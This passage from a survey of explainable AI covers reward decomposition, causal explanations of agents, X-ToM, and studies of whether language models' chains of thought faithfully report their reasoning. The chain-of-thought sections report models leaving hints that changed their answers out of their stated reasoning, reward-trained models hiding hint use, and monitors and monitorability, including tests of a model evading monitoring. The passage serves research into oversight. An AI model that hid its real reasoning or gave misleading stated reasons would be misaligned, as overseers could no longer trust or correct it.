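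Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The difficult part is making each component reflect what the agent will actually do. After each step, the method finds the next action with the highest total across the components and updates every component as if the agent will take that action. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), instead updates each component as if the agent will take the action with the highest value for that component alone.

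The difference was obvious in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. An agent trained with HRA stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. This happened because its component values predicted extra gold from any move that didn't end the game. The gold component was calculated as if the agent would collect gold later, which it never did. The researchers proved that, in problems small enough for a table of values, their own method converges to the correct component values for the best policy.

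"Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition" explains why an agent preferred one action to another by splitting each action's expected reward into components, one for each kind of reward. It subtracts the second action's components from the first's, so a positive difference is an advantage of the chosen action and a negative one is a drawback. When there are many kinds of reward, this list becomes too long, so the paper shortens it to a "minimal sufficient explanation", built around the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh the drawbacks.

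Suppose a learned car faced the same choice between stopping and slowing down, but its designers had divided the costs more finely. The 16 of collision risk that stopping removes consists of 10 for injury to the pedestrian, 5 for injury to the passengers and 1 for damage to the car. The 13 of delay consists of 8 for the passengers, 4 for the driver behind and 1 for a bus further back. The calculation has three steps:

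1. Add up the drawbacks, which come to 13.
2. Add advantages, largest first, until they exceed 13. The two kinds of injury come to 15, so the damage to the car can be left out.
3. Take away the smaller of those two advantages, which leaves 10, and find the fewest drawbacks that exceed it. Delay to the passengers and to the driver behind comes to 12, so the bus can be left out.

The car stopped because the risks to the pedestrian and the passengers together outweighed all the delay. The third step shows that the risk to the pedestrian alone would not have been enough. With only the original two components, delay and collision risk, the explanation could not leave anything out.

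Component values can also show developers that an agent is doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. One test agent learned to land a spacecraft safely, but near the landing pad its choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a reward for being close to the pad. The researchers had expected the penalty for crashing to matter most there. They also found large positive values for kinds of reward that could only be negative, and traced these to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network during training. The total Q-value alone would probably not have revealed either problem.

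The approach needs a reward with recognisable parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) finds these parts after training by giving a language model the code of the controller's reward function and asking it to divide the function into named components. Engineers can check that the components add up to the original reward, but it is harder to check that the names describe them fairly.

### What people learn from reward components

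Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations based on reward components on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas each turn. One group saw a bar chart of the agent's component values for each action, another saw saliency maps of what the agent was responding to, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw it along with any explanation their group received. Finally, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

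People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the control group did (p = 0.005, where p is the probability of so large a difference arising by chance). Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars did better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

The accuracy of predictions, however, varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. On three decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Some complained that they couldn't work out which of the maps and bars mattered.

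The bars did help a few participants find a fault. The agent expected heavy penalties for harming friendly units, even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight people noticed, and all of them had seen the bars. The fault came from the training algorithm, which estimates values as if the agent will keep making the random moves it makes while learning. The finished agent made no random moves. Juozapaitis and colleagues had warned about this weakness. The bars accurately showed the numbers the agent used to choose its actions, but those numbers were poor predictions of what would happen.

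Reward decomposition remains one of the main ways to explain a learned agent's choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later systems that combine it with other methods. Among the works the survey covers that explain actions by their expected outcomes, though, more describe future states (16) than future rewards (10).

### Causal models of what actions achieve

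Component values show what an agent expects to gain from an action, but not how the action would bring that about. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, addressed this with an "action influence model", a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action. Their agent played a simplified version of *StarCraft II*, with four actions and nine variables, such as the number of barracks. The researchers drew the arrows by hand, and a program learned the equations from the agent's recorded games.

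To explain an action, the system follows the arrows from the action to the rewards, then reports the beginning and end of the chain. For a "why not" question, it also works out the chain for the other action and reports the difference. In one example, a user asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The system answers that the agent preferred more supply depots because its goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings. To produce this answer, the system compares the agent's one depot with the three that the equations gave as the best number.

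The team recruited 120 people online and divided them equally into four groups. After training on five game clips, participants made eight predictions about the agent's next action, with two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". The average scores out of 16 were:

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal model | 10.90 |
| Causal model with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
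| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. The causal model was significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and the list of variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed version wasn't significantly better than either. The explanations also didn't significantly affect trust, which Madumal and colleagues thought might be because the agent wasn't a trustworthy player.

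They also measured how often the causal model correctly predicted the agent's actions. It was right about 95 percent of the time in *StarCraft II* with the simplest kind of equation, but only about 57 percent of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose actions vary continuously. Explanations of the robot's actions would therefore have had little connection with what it did.

### Causes in every part of the decision

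Madumal and colleagues modelled the game. Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, and their co-authors instead modelled the calculation that turns an MDP into a policy. This allows a program to look for causes in any part of the MDP, which for the car might include:

- a feature of the current state, such as the distance to the crossing
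- a reward or cost, such as the cost of delay
- a transition probability, such as the chance that the pedestrian steps out
- the value of a future state, such as standing still with the crossing clear

The program changes the values of one or more variables and checks whether the chosen action changes. Sometimes a variable only makes a difference if others change too. Each cause gets a responsibility score, which is higher if more of its possible values would alter the action and if fewer other variables have to change. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially, large problems require approximations.

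One of their examples shows why it helps to include rewards. A robot on a grid turns left at a junction, and the rewards at two of its four goals are causes of the turn. The designers then change the reward for a repair from −1 to 2, and one of the two goals stops being a cause because the robot has learned that it can collect the repair reward repeatedly and will never visit that goal. The robot still turns left, but a developer who saw this explanation would know that the reward was badly designed.

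In the user study, the researchers showed 189 people three short clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, participants ranked seven explanations of the same action. Four came from the new framework, one for each kind of cause, and three came from older methods that use rules of thumb. When an old and a new method gave the same kind of cause, participants preferred the new method's explanation. They also preferred explanations based on the current state to those based on future values, and ranked those based on rewards and transition probabilities lowest. Explanations from an older method that named features of the state ranked above the new ones based on rewards.

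This could mean that passengers want to hear about the road and not about the car's priorities. But none of the participants had to decide whether they agreed with those priorities, which is when knowing the reward would matter most. The study also measured preference, not understanding, and the preferred explanations sometimes contained more information. One older explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The new version added that a collision was 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People may have preferred it for the causes it gave, or just for the extra detail.

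### CausalXRL

Drawing a causal graph by hand becomes impractical in a game with dozens of units. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) infers the graph from recordings of a trained agent. Experts first choose features that people understand, such as the number of barracks on each side. For every pair of features, a statistical model based on many small decision trees estimates how a change in one affects the other, holding the remaining features constant. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5 percent of the estimates have the same sign.

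The result is a global graph of the agent's general strategy and a local graph for each moment, with a number for the strength of each effect. In one scene from the strategy game MicroRTS, the local graph linked the agent's barracks to its long-range units, and those units to a fall in the enemy's heavy units. A few steps later, a new long-range unit did destroy a heavy one.

These arrows show causes only if the features include everything that influences both ends of an arrow. This assumption is strong when the features are only counts of units. If the agent attacks whenever enemies are close to its base, a graph without positions might show the number of enemies as the cause of the attack.

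Zhang and colleagues tested how well the local graphs predicted the agent's actions. In a simplified MicroRTS, the graphs were correct 86.0 percent of the time, compared with 80.3 percent for an ordinary decision tree. In CartPole, a much simpler task of balancing a pole, the tree was more accurate, at 94.1 percent to the graphs' 91.4 percent. The method therefore seems more useful in complicated settings, where a single tree is also harder to read.

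They then recruited eight experienced strategy-game players, who predicted what would happen next both with and without the local graphs. The players were right in all eight cases with the graphs and in four out of eight without them. Without the graphs, they could see importance scores for each feature and look back at earlier moments. The researchers describe the results as exploratory because eight people are too few for a reliable comparison. One player took two arrows in opposite directions for a contradiction until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off.

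### Reasons the policy never used

The main objection to many of these explanations is that they may attribute costs and goals to a policy that never calculated them. The *StarCraft II* agent was model-free, meaning it learned which actions bring reward without learning to predict their effects. It therefore can't have chosen to build supply depots by following the arrows in the researchers' graph. Zhang and colleagues say their graphs are meant to match the agent's behaviour, not its internal reasoning.

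Behaviour alone doesn't settle which costs lie behind it. Suppose an engineer sees only that another car stops above 0.65 and keeps its speed below 0.011, and tries to work out its costs. At least two quite different sets fit perfectly:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 200p | 220p |
| Slow down | 2 + 20p | 2 + 40p |
| Stop | 15 | 28 |
| Stops when p is above | 0.65 | 0.65 |
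| Keeps speed when p is below | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The engineer would tell a passenger that slowing down removes 90 percent of the collision risk with the first set, and about 82 percent with the second. Both answers could be wrong, because the car may have learned to imitate human drivers and never used costs at all.

The objection is much weaker for a planner that chooses by adding up the stated costs. It is also weaker for reward decomposition, because the agent chooses an action by adding up its component values, although the networks that produce those values remain opaque. In both cases, engineers can change a cost and see what the system does. If the invented car's rationale is true, the car should still stop when delay counts for 20 percent more, because stopping would cost 18 and slowing down 18.4. It should slow down when delay counts for 25 percent more, because the costs would then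 be 18.75 and 18.5.

If a policy contains no explicit costs that engineers can change, they can change the situation instead. In a simulator, they could remove the option of slowing down and set p to 0.1. Under the first set of costs, keeping speed would cost 20 and stopping 15, so the car should stop. Under the second set, keeping speed would cost 22 and stopping 28, so it should drive on. This test distinguishes two rationales that ordinary driving could not, provided the car can handle a choice it has never faced before.

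A rationale that passes testing can help predict the car's behaviour even if the car never computed it. A developer who wants to correct that behaviour needs a rationale the car actually computed, because changing a cost term that exists only in the explanation would not affect the car. Some policies, such as the memorised moves of the *Amidar* agent, have no consistent rationale.

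## Reasons that a system states in words

Cost tables and causal graphs take practice to read, so many systems give their reasons in sentences instead. A sentence can express any of the three kinds of explanation, but how the system produced it determines whether it has any connection with the decision.

### Three ways to produce the words

One method is to ask people to explain decisions, either their own or the system's in recordings, and train a second model, a language model, to write similar explanations for new cases. If this model receives only the scene and the action, it has no information about how the system chose. For a car that stops beside a parked van, it would probably write that someone might step out, because most people would say that. It would write the same sentence if a software fault had stopped the car. Engineers can also give it the internal values of the network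 that chose the action, but training still rewards it for matching the human explanation, whether or not that explanation identifies the cause.

Another method is for a program to fill the gaps in a template sentence with words from a parse graph or a planner's records. For the invented car, the result might be "It stopped because slowing down would have added 16 of collision risk." Such a sentence is as faithful as the record behind it, provided the program doesn't skip an important entry. But a template can express only what its designers anticipated, and a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no parse graph or planner to take words from.

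When a language model makes the decision, people can also read the text it writes before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Language models produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can therefore use them later, much as a person uses scratch paper. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering, and some driving models now write reasons before they act.

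A chain of thought has an advantage over the other two kinds of text because it comes before the answer and can influence it. Many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

### Why fluency is no evidence

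Language models learn from human writing, including the reasons people usually give, so they can produce a plausible false reason as easily as a true one. If developers reward a reasoning model only for correct final answers, it earns the same reward whether or not its written reasoning accurately describes how it reached them.

A system's explanation may leave out something that influenced the answer, or it may give a reason that had no influence. Some omission is unavoidable, because a network performs too many calculations per token for a paragraph to list them all.

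### Inserting a cue

The most common test looks for omissions. Researchers plant a cue in the question and check whether the reasoning text mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains mention the hint.

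Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they used sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the final answers but did not appear in any of the chains of thought. An example of such a feature, from Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), is an answer suggested by a supposed expert.

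Those were early models without special training in reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint to test whether reasoning models' chains of thought reflect how they reach their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate a more faithful explanation. Models that learned through further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

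Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. It used 498 questions and took 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of these, the model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. A language model then judged whether each chain openly relied on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for one model to 89.9 percent for another, with no clear relation to size. It also varied with the type of hint:

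| Hint | Chains that openly relied on it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, nearly twice its earlier result. Young thinks more explicit hints, a changed model and a more lenient judge may all have contributed. A second judging procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3 and 98.9 percent for the same chains.

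In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A company that shows its customers only a short justification would therefore hide most of the evidence that a hint had any effect.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A chain that leaves out a hint may still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the cue test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. In their experiments on three fairly small models, the cue test classed at least 80 percent of the chains as unfaithful in every setting. They then asked each model for many chains per question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 0.9 chance of mentioning the hint at least once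 in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's data or was a pattern of black squares beside the answers.

The result for the professor hint is weaker than it sounds. If each chain had only a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would be

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

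Someone who reads a single chain would still miss the hint nine times out of ten. The experiment shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that any particular chain is a good explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava's causal analysis supports their argument better. It separated a hint's influence through the chain of thought from its influence by other routes. Chains that never mentioned the hint could still carry part of its influence. For instance, a hint might lead a model to choose different facts that favour the professor's answer. The text would then show the argument that led to the answer, but not why the model chose those facts.

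### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by altering the chain. If the model gives the same answer whatever the alteration, the chain is not the reason for the answer. Lanham and colleagues ran such tests in 2023 by cutting chains short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks.

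This measure can make a more capable model look less faithful. A model that knows the capital of France doesn't need a chain of thought to name it, so damaging the chain won't change the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that a mid-sized model's answers depended more on its chains than the answers of smaller or larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined that pattern in other models and, as its title suggests, questions whether the measure captures faithfulness or just accuracy.

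Zaman and Srivastava used two tests to check whether answers depended on the chains that had failed the cue test. In the first, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent for one model and hint. In the second, they retrained the model to forget a single reasoning step and asked the question again without a chain. For one model, at least half of the chains suitable for this test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

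The two tests don't always give the same result, because one changes the text and the other changes the model. One of the three models was sensitive to losing its chains but much less sensitive to forgetting the steps in them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the two kinds of test contextual and parametric and finds them "related but asymmetric". It also warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others.

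Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on each sentence of its stated reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by removing one sentence at a time, presenting each sentence alone, and shuffling the order. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative and solved school mathematics problems. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18 percent of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning generally depended more on their sentences, although in Grok-4's reasoning mode only 1.4 percent were necessary on the first task.

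The paper calls unnecessary sentences "decorative", but some of them may have mattered. If two sentences support the same conclusion, removing only one changes nothing, but removing both might. Judging whether a text is positive also takes few steps, so a low score on that task is weak evidence about harder problems.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

A practical test of a stated reason is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this simulatability, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that the DARPA program already used the idea. In a counterfactual version, a reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question.

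Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, with 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. They took most of the altered questions from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five other language models made the predictions, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

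gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, they would remove 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than those that another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. A model's explanations of its own answers must therefore contain some information about that model, not just sensible reasons that any model could supply.

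However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. The stated principle was a good rationale, but it did not predict the model's choice in the altered case.

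The predictors were language models, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such predictors can bypass the explanation. Mayne and colleagues partly correct for this by subtracting the accuracy without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tests human readers, before and after they see the explanation. But as with cost-based rationales, accurate predictions don't prove that the model reasoned as stated.

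Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for explanations of unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was describing a short piece of code and wrongly stated that a function called with 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9. The correct range was 2 to 11. The code named its inputs "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. With those names, the model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers' program renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so only once in 30.

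The program that found this runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour and costs about $1 to $2 each time. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the program's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also trained models to predict how an edit would change the models' own behaviour. This training improved predictions on new kinds of prompt too, but training the models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

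### Comparing the text with what is inside

A network's activations sometimes contain the answer long before its text does. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each reasoning chain, they tried to predict the final answer by applying a probe to the activations, forcing the model to answer immediately with a prompt, and having another language model look for a conclusion in the text so far.

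On MMLU-Redux, an easier set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often identify the answer near the start, while the text gave no conclusion until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text became more accurate together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the rates at which the two became more accurate. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the chain when the probe was confident removed up to 80 percent of the text on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

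The researchers call the unnecessary text "performative". The word fairly describes the text's timing, but text that comes after the answer is settled can still give the right reasons, just as a teacher who already knows the solution to a problem can explain it correctly. The probe identified only which answer the model would give, so it couldn't show whether the reasons in the text were accurate.

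Other work examines which internal concepts a model is able to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the activations, h, would change the activations at the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. It averages these effects over 1,000 texts to give a matrix, J. The lens then converts the activations into scores for every token in the vocabulary:

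scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into tokens, "norm" rescales the values, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations make the model more likely to write, on average across many contexts. Averaging picks out concepts that the model could mention if the occasion arose, as well as words it is about to write.

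To test whether these concepts caused the model's reports, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". They then split the internal representation of each concept into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6 to 7 percent of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

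A network may therefore be unable to directly report much of what it represents. In one example, the model correctly supplied an adjective where a passage needed one, but the concept "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked for the part of speech. If a user asks for the reason afterwards, the model may have to work out a description of a property it used but never represented in words.

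Models can also reason with verbal concepts that they don't write down. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although the copied sentence contained neither. A chain of thought could leave out such steps.

The lens gives an incomplete account because it recognises only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers describe it as an approximation. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model three other tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, but none improved its predictions of how edits would change another model's behaviour. The tools often showed both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they almost never showed that one caused the other.

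### When the model cannot do without the text

Reasoning text should be most informative when the model needs it to complete the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues required work, such as a note about a code change that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

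METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought. It found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. The models often failed a stricter standard that required the text to mention the clue. In an example METR invented, a chain of thought correctly works through the calculation in the clue but says the calculation came from a dream. That source is false, but a reader can still see the calculation that led to the answer.

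A reader who wants to detect a particular kind of behaviour may not need a full explanation. Researchers use the term monitorability for how accurately an observer can predict something specific about a system's behaviour, such as whether it used a clue. METR built an automatic detector that read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It identified 99.3 percent of the runs in which the system used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others.

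At that error rate, most alarms would be false if clue use were rare. If only one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would raise about 39 alarms per 1,000 runs, and only one would be correct. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

A task that requires a chain doesn't guarantee that the chain will mention everything important. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, studied hard tasks such as medical diagnosis. They counted a chain as necessary if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the same answer without one. They then removed a detail about the patient and measured how much less often the model gave the correct diagnosis. The minimum share of correct answers that the detail influenced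 is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the probability of the correct answer with the detail and p₀ is the probability without it. If a model is right 50 percent of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40 percent when it doesn't, R is 0.2. At least 20 percent of the correct chains should then mention that sex played a part.

In the medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers with a necessary chain, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24 percent. The chains almost never stated this. Sex may be relevant to a diagnosis, so its influence isn't necessarily a fault, but a doctor who read the chain wouldn't know about it. The method gives only a rate over many answers, so it can't show whether sex affected any one patient's diagnosis.

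Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both their result and METR's. METR's models had to work through the clue in writing. A diagnosis may need a chain for other parts of the problem, such as converting laboratory values, while the patient's sex affects the answer in a single step or slightly shifts many steps. The researchers expect chains to be informative when the model must spend many consecutive steps on what the reader wants to know about, but they haven't tested this yet.

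Monitorability can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company based this largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In other evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI wants to keep chains of thought useful, but concludes that developers also need ways to check a model that don't rely on them.

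Some safety experts were more concerned about Astra's design. According to Fortune (2026), it uses "looped Transformers". These pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more work before it writes the next token. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models could complete long chains of reasoning without writing any of them down. They did not claim that the technique necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

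## Combining levels in image recognition

The UCLA team built two image-recognition systems that tailor each explanation to the user. X-ToM (2019) combines concept compositions with a model of the user. CX-ToM (2021) combines concepts, counterfactuals and a simpler model of the user. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the psychological term for the ability to work out what others perceive and believe.

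### Three parse graphs

Akula and colleagues designed X-ToM as a game in which the system has a photograph of a person and the user has a blurred copy. The user has to work out, for example, whether the person is walking or running. They can choose questions from a list, such as where the left arm is, and the system answers by unblurring a circular patch of the picture.

The system uses three parse graphs, which are all parts of one And-Or graph of the human body:

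- M is the system's own interpretation of the photograph.
- U-in-M is its estimate of what the user has recognised so far.
- M-in-U is its estimate of what the user expects it to detect.

U-in-M is empty when the game begins. The system updates it after each question, using Bayes' rule:

P(U-in-M | history, question) ∝ P(question | history, U-in-M) × P(history | U-in-M) × P(U-in-M)

The last factor treats all possible graphs as equally likely. The other two come from counts of the questions and dialogues in earlier games. If people who had recognised the legs rarely asked about them, a question about the left leg would suggest that this user hadn't recognised it yet.

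M-in-U comes from a second stage, in which the user sees new, unblurred photographs and predicts what the system will detect in them. In one question, the user sees four photographs and says in which of them the system can correctly detect the left arm.

### Choosing the next patch

The system must decide which body part to reveal, how large and sharp the patch should be, and how it should relate to earlier patches. It must also choose whether to show the part itself (the alpha route), the smaller parts that make it up (beta), or the larger region that suggested it (gamma). A neural network learned to make these choices by reinforcement learning, from games that about 2,400 online workers played with 1,000 sports photographs.

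After each patch, the user tried to solve the task, then rated their confidence and their satisfaction with the explanations from 1 to 5. The reward after i patches was

reward = (1 / i) × exp(success × confidence × satisfaction / cost)

where success is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Dividing by i favours short dialogues. For a given cost, the system earns least when the user is confident, satisfied and wrong.

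The cost depends on how much each patch reveals:

content = 1 + ½ log(4π² × size² × sharpness²)

cost = sum of 1 / content over all the patches

Akula and colleagues say that a high cost means the patches revealed a lot, and that they wanted to avoid overwhelming the user. But the formula has content in the denominator, so patches that reveal more have a lower cost. With natural logarithms, the smallest and blurriest patch has a content of 2.98 and a cost of 0.34, while the largest and sharpest has a content of 7.05 and a cost of 0.14. As printed, the formula favors revealing large, sharp patches when the user is answering correctly. The mistake could be in the formula or in its explanation. Either way, each extra patch adds to the cost, so the formula still favors keeping successful dialogues short.

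The team then tested the trained system and a version trained without U-in-M in 500 new games each. In another 100 games, they used patches that three graduate students had agreed on.

| Source of the patches | Tasks solved | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| X-ToM | 81.3% | 10.5 |
| X-ToM without its model of the user | 77.1% | 28 |
| Graduate students | 78.9% | 6 |

The model of the user mainly saved time. Akula and colleagues describe the two versions' success rates as similar, and a difference of about four points over 500 games each could be chance. Even fewer patches were needed when students chose them, so the system had room to improve. Of X-ToM's patches, 48.7 percent showed a new part and 26 percent added detail to earlier patches.

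A more basic problem is that the reward depends on whether the user recognises the picture, not on whether they understand how the system recognised it. In one example, a method that picked the evidence with the most influence on the system chose three patches on the person's right arm. X-ToM showed the left arm, the right arm and the lower body. X-ToM's choice makes it easier to see whether someone is walking, but doesn't show that the strongest evidence was all in the right arm.

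### Scoring justified trust

Comparing M-in-U with M shows how well the user can predict the system. Akula and colleagues turn this into three scores:

justified positive trust = detections the user foresaw / all detections

justified negative trust = failures the user foresaw / all failures

reliance = detections and failures the user foresaw / all parts

They calculate each score for the alpha, beta and gamma routes, add the three results, and average the totals over all games.

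For a single route, suppose the system finds 8 body parts and misses 4. If the user correctly predicts 6 of the 8 successes and 1 of the 4 misses, justified positive trust is 6/8 (0.75), justified negative trust is 1/4 (0.25), and reliance is 7/12 (about 0.58).

Reliance is an average of the other two scores, weighted by how many parts the system finds and how many it misses. Akula and colleagues describe it as proportional to the sum of those scores, which isn't quite what the formula gives. A user who correctly predicted 4 finds and 3 misses would still have a reliance of 7/12, but the sum of their other two scores would be 1.25 instead of 1.

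This makes reliance a poor measure by itself when a system usually succeeds. Someone who blindly expected the system to find all 12 parts would have a reliance of 8/12, or 0.67, higher than that of the user who foresaw one of the misses. Only the first person's justified negative trust, which would be 0, shows that they cannot predict when the system will fail.

### A test in X-ToM's own vocabulary

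The team recruited 120 people with no background in computer vision and divided them into three groups. One group used X-ToM, another saw the system's answers with saliency maps, and the third saw only the answers. The X-ToM group scored significantly higher on all three measures (p < 0.01). The group with saliency maps did no better than the group that saw only the answers, and its members rated their own reliance on the system slightly lower.

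One objection is that the test questions use vocabulary that users learn from X-ToM. Some ask where the system would detect a left arm, for example, while others ask which small part of an image contributes most to inferring the larger part around it. X-ToM had shown its users this kind of relationship between parts, whereas a saliency map only highlights pixels. Some of X-ToM's advantage may therefore come from practice with this kind of question.

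The objection accounts for only part of the result. All three groups had an introduction to how the system worked, and the test used new photographs, so nobody could answer from memory. Some questions, such as whether the system will detect a left arm, are also about the system's behaviour. But the questions about which part supports another are closer to a test of X-ToM's own scheme. A fairer comparison would ask everyone to predict the system's final answer, such as "walking" or "running", which requires no special vocabulary. The study is good evidence that people can learn X-ToM's scheme from using it, but weaker evidence that they learn nothing from saliency maps.

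It also doesn't show that modelling the user increased justified trust, because none of the three groups used X-ToM without U-in-M. The only test of that version measured how quickly people recognised blurred pictures.

In a small follow-up, eight people took the test repeatedly. Their reliance on the system improved after two or three sessions for parts it detected directly, but only after four or five for parts it inferred from other parts. A single session may therefore be too short for people to learn how such a system combines evidence.

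### Finding a fault-line

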